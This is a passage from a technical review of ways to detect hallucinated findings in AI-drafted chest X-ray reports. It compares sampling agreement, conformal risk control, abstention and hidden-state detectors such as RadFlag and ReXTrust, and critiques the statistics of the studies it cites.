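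The table also gives a rough estimate of AUROC. With a single threshold, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the share of hallucinated sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences flagged. That gives 0.61 for MedVersa and 0.58 for RaDialog. The true values are probably somewhat higher, because the full score from 0 to 10 ranks sentences more finely than one cut-off.

### A score from RadGraph entities

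Judging entailment with a large language model is slow. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, replaced GPT-4 with RadGraph's parser and compared the entity–label pairs that it extracts. For a sentence s and N sampled reports r₁ to r_N, the uncertainty score is

U(s) = (1/N) × Σ [1 − |g(s) ∩ g(rₜ)| / |g(s)|]

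Here g(s) is the set of pairs in the sentence, and g(rₜ) is the set of pairs in sample t. The fraction is the share of the sentence's pairs that also occur in that sample. The score is 0 if every sample contains every pair and 1 if no sample contains any, so a high score suggests a hallucination, whereas in RadFlag a low count does.

Take the sentence "Small left pleural effusion", which has four pairs: "small" (present), "left" (anatomy), "pleural" (anatomy) and "effusion" (present). With five samples, the calculation might go like this:

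| Sample | Pairs found | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Small bilateral pleural effusions. | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| No pleural effusion. | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Small right pleural effusion. Left basilar atelectasis. | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Blunting of the left costophrenic angle. | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |

The uncertainty is (0 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 0 + 0.75) / 5 = 0.40. The fourth sample counts as full agreement even though it names the opposite side, the same weakness as in RadGraph's entity precision. The last sample probably describes the same small effusion, yet it counts as heavily against the sentence as the third sample, which denies any effusion. In the second sample, "effusions" doesn't match "effusion". So differences in wording still affect the RadGraph score, though less than they affect token probabilities.

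This method also treats unmentioned normal findings differently from RadFlag. If the draft contains "no pneumothorax" and a sample omits pneumothorax, the pair is missing from that sample and the uncertainty score rises. This makes the score more sensitive than RadFlag's to false negations, but it also raises the score of many harmless normal sentences.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on MIMIC-CXR with RaDialog and with a drafting model from the CheXpert Plus project, taking ten samples per image at a temperature of 1. They compared each sentence's score with its RadGraph entity precision against the reference report. The correlation was −0.52 for RaDialog and −0.55 for the other model, so more uncertain sentences tended to be less precise. Some of that correlation may arise because both the score and the precision are computed with RadGraph. If a draft expresses a true finding in unusual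 words, those words are probably missing from both the samples and the reference report, so the sentence looks both uncertain and wrong.

### What the 82.9% measures

In 82.9% of RaDialog's reports, the sentence with the highest uncertainty also had the lowest precision. The sentence with the lowest uncertainty had the highest precision in only 59.1% of them. The other model's rates were similar, at 81.2% and 59.6%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the score is good for finding bad sentences but poor for identifying safe ones, because some hallucinated sentences get low uncertainty.

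The paper doesn't give a chance level, so the rates are difficult to interpret. In a report of seven sentences with no ties, a random pick would find the least precise one 14% of the time. But a sentence with two pairs can only have a precision of 0, 0.5 or 1, so ties are likely. Suppose the seven precisions are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. If any of the tied sentences counts as a match, a random pick finds a least precise sentence 43% of the time and the most precise one 14% of the time. In reports like that, 59.1% for the most precise sentence would be further above chance than 82.9% for the least precise. If most reports had several fully matching sentences and a single least precise one, the 82.9% would be further above chance. The paper doesn't explain how it counted ties, so the gap between the two rates is weak evidence that errors concentrate among the confident sentences.

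Some matches also come from a rule for sentences that RadGraph can't parse, such as "The patient is status post sternotomy" (an operation that opens the breastbone). Wang and colleagues give these sentences the maximum uncertainty, 1, and a precision of −1, which is lower than any other sentence's. A report with one such sentence will therefore usually count as a success whatever the samples contain. If 30% of reports had such a sentence and all of them counted as successes, the success rate in the remaining reports would be about 76%.

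Every report also has a least precise sentence, even when all its sentences are correct. The 82.9% therefore measures how well the score ranks sentences within a report. It isn't comparable with RadFlag's 73%, which is the share of flagged sentences that were wrong.

Automatically deleting suspicious sentences does little good with either method. Deleting the sentences RadFlag flagged raised MedVersa's RadGraph entity precision from 0.379 to 0.395 but lowered recall from 0.275 to 0.256. When Wang and colleagues removed the most uncertain 13% of RaDialog's sentences, RadGraph precision rose from 0.215 to 0.229, compared with 0.217 after random deletion, but the GREEN score fell from 0.294 to 0.288. They consider deletion too coarse because one sentence often contains several claims. The methods seem better suited to showing a radiologist which sentences to check than to editing the draft.

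### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement among drafts shows how consistently a model makes a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the model misreads a skin fold as the edge of a collapsed lung, it may report a pneumothorax in all eleven drafts, and neither score would then flag the error.

Additional samples don't solve this. Assume that each sample repeats a given error with a fixed probability and that a sentence needs support from 60% of the samples to escape a flag, as it does for MedVersa. The chance of a flag is then:

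| Probability that a sample repeats the error | Flagged with 10 samples | Flagged with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 62% | 97% |
| 70% | 15% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.2% | nearly 0% |

Sampling more drafts gives a better estimate of how often the model makes a claim. But if the model makes a false claim in 70% of drafts, a better estimate only makes the method more likely to miss it.

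Such errors seem to be common. Of MedVersa's 522 hallucinated sentences, 375 had at least partial support from six or more of the ten samples. Some of those were errors of detail, and some of GPT-4's labels were wrong, but these probably don't account for all 375.

Training data is one likely cause of errors that repeat across drafts. Wang and Li found that the models in their benchmark most often invented common findings, such as lung opacity, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. The same models missed 71% of pneumothoraces and 75% of fractures, which are rare in the data. Each model answered each prompt only once, at temperature 0, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether errors repeat. But a bias learned in training should affect every draft, and generating more drafts with the same model can't correct it. In the extreme case, a model that received no image could write the same normal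 report every time.

In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times. They grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy of the group sizes, which is zero when all 15 answers mean the same. They discarded questions with high entropy. GPT-4.1 was right on 12.8% of the 125 questions that asked about an abnormality. Its entropy was below the stricter cut-off on 31 of these, and it was right on three of the 31 (9.7%). The more consistent answers were therefore no more accurate, although the cut-off still allows a nine-to-six split between two answers, so a question could pass without unanimous answers.

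Filtering raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained, mostly by changing the mix of questions. The filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about the type of scan, which are easy, but only 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. This change in the mix would have raised overall accuracy to about 69% even if accuracy within each category had stayed the same. In a draft report, the equivalent would be keeping "frontal chest radiograph" and flagging the diagnoses.

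Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, try to catch repeated errors by checking whether the answers depend on the image. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, splits the draft into single claims and writes a question for each. The drafting model answers each question ten times from the original image, with slight changes such as cropping, and again from a copy degraded with noise. For each distinct answer c, the method combines the two probabilities as

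2 × P(c | original) − P(c | noisy)

It converts these values into probabilities with a softmax and uses their entropy as the uncertainty score. Suppose the model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.9 and "no" with 0.1. If the noisy image gives the same probabilities, the score is 0.62. If the noise changes them to 0.5 each, the score is 0.45. Ordinary entropy would be 0.33 in both cases. A claim therefore gets a lower uncertainty score when degrading the image changes the answer. The method's weakness is that some true answers also stay the same, for instance when an effusion is so large that it remains obvious despite the noise.

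### Newer models, CT and other images

The UniVRSE paper also reports the clearest test of a RadFlag-style score on other models. It adapts RadFlag's agreement score to single claims and tests it on drafts for two sets of chest X-rays, CheXpert Plus (234 studies) and IU-Xray (590 studies). The table gives AUROC values. "Best token score" is the highest AUROC among four measures based on token probabilities or entropy, and "semantic entropy" is the entropy of answers grouped by meaning.

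| Drafting model and dataset | Best token score | RadFlag-style agreement | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, CheXpert Plus | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| MedGemma-4B, IU-Xray | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B, CheXpert Plus | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B, IU-Xray | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, CheXpert Plus | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
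| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, IU-Xray | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Agreement is clearly better than token scores in two of the six rows and about equal in the others. Token probabilities therefore work better in practice than the wording argument implies, at least when the detector picks the best of several token scores. On MedGemma, the best of the three models at describing these X-rays, agreement performs close to chance. UniVRSE scores highest in every row, but it beats semantic entropy by five points at most, and its developers ran the comparison. DeepSeek-V3 also supplied the labels by comparing each claim with the reference report, so its mistakes may have lowered all the values.

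Scoring sentences by their agreement with drafts from other models, rather than with more drafts from the same model, did better than the RadFlag-style score in only two of the six rows. Different models make many of the same mistakes. In Wang and Li's benchmark, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.46, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Part of that correlation may come from the prompts, some of which were harder for every model.

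In a larger sampling study, *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) drew 32 reports per chest X-ray from 13 drafting set-ups. They used the samples to choose a final set of findings, but did not test whether agreement could flag hallucinated ones. They caution that the share of samples asserting a finding isn't the probability that the patient has it. On MIMIC-CXR, replacing a simple majority vote with a threshold tuned for the average F1 over 14 labels raised that average by 0.064, with gains for all 13 set-ups. A 50% cutoff is therefore not a natural boundary between true and false findings.

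No published study appears to have tested RadFlag or the RadGraph-based score on CT or MRI reports, or the RadGraph-based score on drafting models other than the original two. The nearest evidence comes from questions about single images. GPT-4.1's accuracy on CT questions rose from 31.7% to 45.2% with the stricter filter, which left 31 of 60 questions. GPT-4o's fell from 35% to 20%, but only five questions remained. The researchers chose each CT slice by hand, whereas a model drafting a CT report has to find the abnormality among hundreds of slices.

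Agreement may also not work well on CT. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) finds that recent models for 3D CT tend to produce a few generic reports regardless of the patient. If a model writes nearly the same report for different patients, its repeated drafts for one patient will probably agree too, and their agreement will reveal little about the scan.

### The cost of sampling

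Both methods need eleven reports for every one that a radiologist reads. This takes eleven times as much computation, though a hospital can shorten the wait by generating the reports in parallel. Wang and colleagues found that a related score for whole reports stopped improving at about seven samples, which suggests that ten may be more than necessary.

Comparing the samples can cost more than generating them. RadFlag sends GPT-4 one request per sentence, about seven per draft, and each request contains all ten samples. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 takes 27 seconds to compare one pair of reports, so the 25 comparisons in a design with five samples would take 675 seconds. Using RadGraph avoids these requests, but its matching is cruder, as shown above. In Wienholt and colleagues' study, one question cost about $0.72 with GPT-4o, including $0.61 to check whether the 15 answers meant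 the same thing. At $0.72 per claim, checking seven claims in a draft would cost about $5.

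## Scoring whole reports and choosing a threshold

A hospital can use a score for the whole draft to withhold the least reliable drafts and leave those images to a radiologist, which is called abstention. Both sampling methods can supply such a score. Wang and colleagues measure how much a draft disagrees with its samples overall, and Zhang and colleagues count the draft's flagged sentences.

### Average disagreement with the samples

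For a draft and T sampled reports on the same image, Wang and colleagues' score is

U(draft) = (1/T) × Σ [1 − GREEN(draft, sample t)]

GREEN normally compares a draft with the radiologist's report, but here each sample takes the place of that report. If five samples give GREEN values of 0.80, 0.67, 0.50, 0.75 and 0, the uncertainty is (0.20 + 0.33 + 0.50 + 0.25 + 1) / 5 = 0.46. Unlike the sentence scores, this uncertainty also rises when the samples mention a finding the draft leaves out, because GREEN counts missing findings.

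Wang and colleagues compared the score with three simpler ones: the similarity of the samples' wording, predictive entropy (computed from token probabilities) and predictive entropy adjusted for length. The table gives each score's correlation with the quality of RaDialog's drafts, measured against the reference reports. A more negative correlation is better. RadCliQ's sign is reversed so that a higher value means a better draft, as with the other quality metrics.

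| Quality metric | Disagreement (GREEN) | Similarity of wording | Predictive entropy | Entropy adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.53 | −0.39 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| RadCliQ-v0 | −0.41 | −0.37 | −0.28 | −0.23 |
| BERTScore | −0.41 | −0.38 | −0.29 | −0.22 |
| RadGraph precision | −0.34 | −0.31 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| RadGraph recall | −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| BLEU | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

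The first row uses GREEN both to compute the uncertainty and to judge the draft. If GREEN misreads a phrase in the draft, it may give the draft a lower score against both the samples and the reference report, which strengthens the correlation. The disagreement score beats similarity of wording by 0.14 on GREEN, but by at most 0.04 on any other metric. For the CheXpert Plus drafting model, the gap is 0.12 on GREEN, and similarity of wording does slightly better on BLEU and RadGraph recall.

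The other metrics may also be less accurate. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists judged 970 drafts, ten for each of 97 patients, against the images. Averaged over each patient's drafts, GREEN had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the radiologists' verdicts, compared with 0.48 for RadCliQ and 0.37 for RadGraph F1. The true strength of Wang and colleagues' score is probably between the value in the first row and those in the rows below it. The score is much weaker for patients with a pneumothorax, for whom its correlation with GREEN is only −0.08.

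Withholding the most uncertain 20% of drafts raised the average GREEN score of the rest by a relative 10% for RaDialog and 9.2% for the CheXpert Plus model. If RaDialog's average over all drafts was the 0.294 that Wang and colleagues report in their sentence-deletion test, the accepted drafts averaged about 0.32 and the withheld ones about 0.18. The uncertainty score does identify worse drafts, but the accepted ones are still far from reliable.

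Abstention also reduced invented references to earlier exams. Wang and colleagues searched the drafts for 43 text fragments that usually indicate one. As they withheld more of the uncertain drafts, both the share of drafts with a fragment and the average number of fragments per draft fell, whereas withholding drafts at random changed neither. This makes sense if the model inserts "unchanged" in some samples but not others. But longer drafts have more room for both such phrases and disagreement between samples, so length may explain part of the effect. Withholding also discards a whole draft to remove one phrase that a text search can find.

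### Rank-calibration error

Correlation measures how closely quality follows a straight line as uncertainty rises. Rank-calibration error considers only the order. The reports are sorted by uncertainty into B groups of equal size, and each group b has an average uncertainty U_b and an average quality Q_b. The error is

RCE = (1/B) × Σ_b | #{groups with quality ≥ Q_b} − #{groups with uncertainty ≤ U_b} | / (B − 1)

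where # means "the number of". Suppose four groups, from least to most uncertain, have average GREEN scores of 0.45, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.15. The second and third groups are in the wrong order, and each is one place off. The error is therefore (0 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.17. A perfect order gives 0.

Measured against GREEN with 20 groups, Wang and colleagues' score has a rank-calibration error of 0.015 for RaDialog, compared with 0.045 for each of the three simpler scores. Measured against RadCliQ, its error is 0.02, compared with 0.04 for similarity of wording, 0.09 for predictive entropy and 0.145 for length-adjusted predictive entropy. All of these are well below the average of about 0.35 for 20 groups in random order. Even predictive entropy, whose correlation is only −0.33, puts the groups in nearly the right order. Averaging over a group hides the differences between individual reports,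 so a low rank-calibration error doesn't mean that the score can distinguish a good draft from a bad one.

### Counting flagged sentences

RadFlag withholds a draft if the number of flagged sentences reaches a second threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried three values for this threshold on their 208 test images, again using GPT-4 to count hallucinated sentences by comparing the drafts with the reference reports.

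| Drafting model | Flagged sentences needed | Drafts withheld | Hallucinations per withheld draft | Hallucinations per accepted draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 2 | 57 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| MedVersa | 3 | 24 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| MedVersa | 4 | 11 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| RaDialog | 2 | 61 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| RaDialog | 3 | 25 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| RaDialog | 4 | 13 | 4.6 | 2.9 |

With a threshold of two, RadFlag withholds 27% of MedVersa's drafts, and these contain about 46% of all the hallucinated sentences. The 151 accepted drafts still average 1.9 hallucinations each, down from 2.5 for the full set, so a radiologist would have to check them just as carefully. RadFlag separates RaDialog's drafts less well, and the published figures for them are inconsistent, because the withheld and accepted drafts both have a better average RadCliQ than the full set.

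The count isn't adjusted for length, so a long draft has more chances to reach the threshold. RaDialog's withheld drafts also covered more of what the radiologists had reported, with a RadGraph entity recall of 0.262, versus 0.232 for the accepted drafts. Abstention can therefore discard some of the more complete drafts. Dividing the count by the number of sentences would remove the direct effect of length, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that version.

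### Conformal risk control

Zhang and colleagues chose the report threshold by looking at how many drafts it would withhold. For the sentence threshold, they used conformal risk control, a method that keeps the average of a chosen error below a set limit. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 labels every sentence in 300 drafts, the calibration set, by comparing it with the reference report.
2. For each possible threshold, a sentence has a loss of 1 if RadFlag would flag it even though the reference report fully supports it. Otherwise its loss is 0.
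3. The user sets a tolerance, α. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.05 for their main results.
4. The software picks the threshold that flags the most sentences while keeping the average loss, plus a small correction, at or below α.

The rule comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*:

λ̂ = inf { λ : n/(n+1) × R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α }

Here λ is the setting to be chosen, n is the number of calibration examples, R(λ) is their average loss, and B is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for RadFlag. "Inf" means the smallest λ that meets the condition. The correction accounts for the possibility that the next example has a loss of B. RadFlag's calibration set has roughly 2,000 sentences, so with α at 0.05, at most 99 of them can be wrongly flagged.

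The formula printed in the RadFlag paper multiplies the average loss by (n+1)/n instead of n/(n+1), which makes almost no difference with 2,000 sentences. More seriously, Angelopoulos and colleagues require a loss that never increases as λ increases, but a higher RadFlag threshold flags more sentences, so its loss can only stay the same or increase. Taken literally, the formula would select a threshold of zero, which flags nothing. The reported thresholds of six for MedVersa and four for RaDialog suggest that Zhang and colleagues took the largest value that met the condition. This is valid because setting λ to ten minus the threshold reverses the direction and satisfies the theorem, so the error is probably only in the notation.

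Reversing the direction doesn't help with every loss. A radiologist might prefer to limit the share of flags that are wrong, but that share can rise or fall as the threshold increases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can move in both directions, the average error can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the value of α. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restates their remedy, which replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee, but the resulting threshold may flag very little.

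### What the 5% refers to

When Zhang and colleagues tested RadFlag on MedVersa at an α of 0.05, it flagged 147 hallucinated and 54 correct sentences. It left 375 hallucinated and 852 correct sentences unflagged.

| | MedVersa, α = 0.05 | MedVersa, α = 0.02 | RaDialog, α = 0.05 | RaDialog, α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct sentences flagged | 54 | 19 | 61 | 24 |
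| As a share of all sentences | 3.8% | 1.3% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| As a share of correct sentences | 6.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Hallucinated sentences flagged | 147 (28%) | 84 (16%) | 153 (24%) | 84 (13%) |
| Flags that were right | 73% | 82% | 71% | 78% |

Zhang and colleagues describe α informally as a limit on the proportion of factual statements that RadFlag flags. For MedVersa that proportion is 54 of 906, or 6.0%, which is above the limit. The method instead controls flagged factual sentences as a proportion of all sentences, which is 54 of 1,428, or 3.8%. This figure is lower because the average includes hallucinated sentences, which always have a loss of 0.

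The limit on flagging correct sentences is looser when the drafting model is worse. About 63% of MedVersa's sentences are correct, so an average loss of 5% would allow RadFlag to flag 7.9% of the correct ones. For RaDialog, with 52% correct, it would allow 9.5%. Calibrating on correct sentences alone would provide the guarantee as informally described, but the MedVersa threshold would probably have to be lower than six.

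Lowering α to 0.02 makes the flags more reliable, but RadFlag then finds only 16% of MedVersa's hallucinated sentences instead of 28%. Neither setting limits how many hallucinations RadFlag misses.

The guarantee also depends on GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 labeled 54 of MedVersa's flagged sentences "correct" and 147 "hallucinated". If these labels are wrong as often as in the comparison with clinicians (14% of "supported" labels and 19% of "unsupported" ones), about 46 of the 54 and 28 of the 147 were actually correct. That would make 74 wrong flags, or 5.2% of all sentences, slightly above the limit.

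Even with perfect labels, the limit holds only on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is over both the calibration data and the new case. A hospital, however, would normally calibrate once and keep the result. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of gut polyps with a limit of 10%, using 1,000 random splits of the data. The average error was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so the limit was probably exceeded in almost half of the splits.

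### When the guarantee fails

The theorem assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Sentences from the same draft don't fit this assumption well. They describe one image, and RadFlag compares them with the same ten samples, so its mistakes tend to cluster within drafts. The 2,000 sentences from 300 drafts therefore contain less information than 2,000 unrelated ones would.

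One solution is to calibrate on whole drafts and define the loss as the share of a draft's sentences that RadFlag wrongly flags. With 300 drafts and an α of 0.05, the average calibration loss would have to be at most 4.7%, so the stricter method would lower the limit only slightly.

Repeat patients cause a similar problem. The test portion of MIMIC-CXR has 3,269 studies from only 293 patients, according to Kontogeorgis and colleagues, who kept just the first study for each patient. Zhang and colleagues drew 508 reports from the same portion, so some patients must appear more than once. Their random split into calibration and test reports probably put some of these patients in both sets, which could make the threshold look more dependable than it would be for new patients.

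A different hospital may have sicker patients, other scanners or other reporting habits. If the calibration cases are independent draws from one hospital, the average loss at another can exceed α by as much as the total variation distance between the two hospitals' case distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. A distance of 0.10 could raise a 5% limit on the average loss to 15%, and a hospital will rarely know the distance.

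If only the mix of cases changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Reweighting doesn't help if radiologists at the new hospital apply different standards. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) found that a change in how experts define the correct answer made an AI system's predictions unreliable, and recommended calibrating any ready-made model before use. Changing the drafting model also requires new calibration. At the same α, Zhang and colleagues' threshold was six for MedVersa and four for RaDialog.

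### Guarantees for accepted reports

A hospital that withholds some drafts will mainly want to know how many of the accepted ones are bad. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, limit that share directly. They train a small model to predict a draft's quality from features such as the similarity of repeated samples. For each new draft, they then compute

p = (1 + number of bad calibration drafts with an equal or higher predicted quality) / (n + 1)

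If two of 149 calibration drafts are bad but have a predicted quality at least as high as the new draft's, p is (2 + 1)/(149 + 1), or 0.02. A small p means few bad drafts have a predicted quality this high. To process m new drafts together, the method sorts their p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is no greater than αk/m, and accepts the k drafts with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share α of the accepted drafts will be bad.

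Gui and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-CXR with a small drafting model, and the share of bad drafts stayed within the limit on average over 500 runs. About 500 reference reports were enough for training and calibration together. But a draft only had to match the reference report on 12 of CheXbert's 14 labels to count as good, so one that missed a pneumothorax and invented a consolidation could still pass. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert's scores can differ from human judgments and suggest using human labels.

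Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, extend the approach to errors of varying size. They distinguish a limit on the average loss over all drafts, with rejected drafts counted as zero, from a limit on the average loss over accepted drafts only. If a system accepts 10 of 100 drafts, each with a loss of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first average is 0.04 and the second is 0.4. A hospital could therefore meet a 5% limit on the first average while accepting only bad drafts. RadFlag's limit also covers all sentences rather than only flagged ones, and wrong flags make up 3.8% of MedVersa's sentences but 27% of the flags. With only 100 calibration reports from MIMIC-CXR, Bai and Jin's method kept both averages close to or below their targets. They also measured errors with CheXbert labels.

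Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested whether a guarantee based on CheXbert holds when radiologists judge the drafts. They studied a different kind of guarantee, from *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), which gives the user a set of drafts that should, with a chosen probability, include at least one acceptable draft. MedGemma wrote ten drafts for each patient. The radiologists accepted a draft if it had no error or omission in any category they considered relevant for that patient. By this standard, they accepted 39% of the drafts and rejected 30 of the 97 original reports.

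CheXbert's F1 had no positive correlation with these verdicts (−0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.09). The researchers still used it to calibrate on 196 other patients. They counted a draft as acceptable if its F1 was at least 0.4, and aimed for 70% of sets to contain an acceptable draft. The original method achieved 75–76%, but only by including more than nine of the ten drafts in the average set. A newer method, SCOPE-Gen, achieved 67–68% with about five. With 97 patients, chance could easily explain that shortfall. The result also depended heavily on the F1 cut-off, and at 0.6 neither method could produce a usable set for the 70% target.

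Even when the set included all ten drafts, only 77% of patients had a draft that the radiologists accepted, so no threshold could have reached a 90% target.

Calibrating on the radiologists' verdicts removes the mismatch, but these labels are scarce. With 77 patients for calibration and a 70% target, the original method produced a usable threshold in at most six of 100 random splits. The more stable version of SCOPE-Gen always produced one, but its sets averaged 8.6 of the ten drafts, far more than a radiologist could reasonably read for each patient.

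## Detectors trained on the model's internal activations

Comparing repeated drafts can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, but the model's internal activations (hidden states) may still differ between true and false findings. A detector that learns this difference needs only one draft per image. To train it, developers need access to the model's weights and thousands of findings labelled right or wrong.

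### Information that doesn't reach the text

Each hidden state consists of several thousand numbers, but the model adds only one token to the draft at each step, so most of the information never reaches the text. For example, the image encoder might detect the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung, but the model might still write "no pneumothorax" because that phrase is far more common in the training reports. The hidden states could then still contain a trace of the line.

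Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked open models whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B answered "no" every time, even for 432 X-rays from the SIIM-ACR dataset on which radiologists had outlined one. To test whether the models' activations contained information about the pneumothorax, they trained a logistic regression probe on the final-layer hidden state from which each model chose its answer. The probe separated X-rays with and without a pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT. For Lingshu-7B, which found 86% of the same pneumothoraces, the AUROC was 0.85.

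The evidence is weaker on a second dataset, ChestX-ray14, where the probe scored only 0.55 for Qwen and 0.61 for HuatuoGPT. Many patients in that dataset already had a chest drain, the tube that treats a pneumothorax, and the probe partly detected the drain. On the 92 positive X-rays without a drain, the probe scored below 0.5 for both models. Ranking the ChestX-ray14 images by the probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked slightly better than the probe (0.59 and 0.64), so the token probabilities contain some information that is missing from the text.

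A probe for pneumothorax is also not yet an error detector, which has to learn when the hidden states and the written finding disagree.

### How ReXTrust scores a finding

Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ReXTrust*, built such a detector for reports by MedVersa. ReXTrust scores one finding at a time:

1. The researchers split MedVersa's draft into single findings. "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" becomes three.
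2. Layer 16 of MedVersa supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token in the finding.
3. A linear layer shortens each vector to 1,024 numbers and adds a code for the token's position.
4. A self-attention module combines information across tokens, for instance from "left" and "effusion". It replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens in the finding, and it learns which tokens should get the most weight. Eight such averages run in parallel.
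5. ReXTrust averages the results over the tokens and passes them through another linear layer. A final step computes a weighted sum z and converts it to a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The hidden states came from reports on the test portion of MIMIC-CXR. Hardy and colleagues trained on 1,923 studies from 231 patients and tested on 424 studies from 58 other patients. GPT-4o labelled each finding against the reference report, as GPT-4 had done in the RadFlag study. The researchers trained five versions of the detector on overlapping parts of the training data and averaged their weights. They also tried other layers, and performance stopped improving near layer 16.

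### Seven detectors on the same findings

| Detector | Basis of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | Hidden states of the whole finding, combined by self-attention | 0.875 |
| ReXTrust without self-attention | Hidden state of each token separately, then an average of the token scores | 0.868 |
| RadFlag | Agreement with drafts sampled at a higher temperature | 0.800 |
| Token entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens | 0.736 |
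| UniHD | Evidence from separate tools, including chest X-ray models | 0.657 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | How likely the model was to express the same meaning at that point | 0.654 |
| EigenScore | Similarity between the hidden states of several sampled sentences | 0.603 |

ReXTrust was trained on labels of the same kind as those in the test, while RadFlag and the other baselines were not. Its lead therefore comes from the labelled examples as well as the hidden states. EigenScore also uses hidden states, but without such labels it came last. Self-attention, the most complex part of ReXTrust's design, added only 0.007.

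RadFlag's 0.800 is far above the rough estimate of 0.61 from its single threshold. Splitting sentences into single claims may have helped.

The 95% confidence interval for ReXTrust, 0.862 to 0.888, is about as narrow as 3,000 independent findings would give. But all the findings came from 58 patients, with about seven studies each, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Hardy and colleagues also combined the two best methods, weighting ReXTrust's score at 0.8 and RadFlag's at 0.2. This raised the AUROC by 0.007, to 0.882. The small gain suggests that the hidden states already contain most of what RadFlag detects, although a different weighting might have gained more. To use the combination, a hospital would have to generate ten more drafts per image and pay for the comparisons.

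### What ReXTrust may have learned

ReXTrust learns to predict GPT-4o's labels, including any systematic mistakes in them. Its score of 0.875 is higher than the roughly 0.83 that a perfect detector would get on labels as unreliable as those in the RadFlag study. GPT-4o's labels may be more accurate than those, especially for single findings, but part of the score could also come from learning GPT-4o's mistakes.

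A much simpler rule, flagging every positive statement and no negative ones, might also score well. Most negative statements are true, and the labelling rules count them as correct even when the reference report doesn't mention the disease, whereas a positive statement must match the report in every detail. If 85% of the hallucinated findings and 25% of the correct ones were positive, the rule would have an AUROC of 0.80 (0.5 plus half the difference), the same as RadFlag's. With 90% and 15%, its AUROC would match ReXTrust's. These percentages are illustrative, because Hardy and colleagues don't report the real ones. The four examples in their paper fit the rule, with risks of 0.89 and 0.96 for the two positive findings and 0.01 and 0.08 for the two negative ones, one of which was wrong. In the ventilated patient's draft, the rule would flag the invented consolidation but miss the false "no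 pneumothorax".

No published study appears to have reported this baseline for ReXTrust. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) includes a similar control for a different kind of detector, a language model that takes a report and scores from the image as input. The control is a classifier that uses seven coarse features, including whether the report affirms any finding and how many it affirms.

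Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*. They retrained ReXTrust on about 200,000 sentences from another drafting model, MAIRA-2, and compared it with a small language model that uses the draft and the clinical context, such as the reason for the examination, to predict whether each sentence is correct. This second verifier has no access to the image or the hidden states.

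| Detector | AUROC on 1,465 MAIRA-2 sentences | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text verifier, 3 billion parameters | 0.841 | 0.821–0.861 |
| Text verifier, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.834 | 0.815–0.853 |
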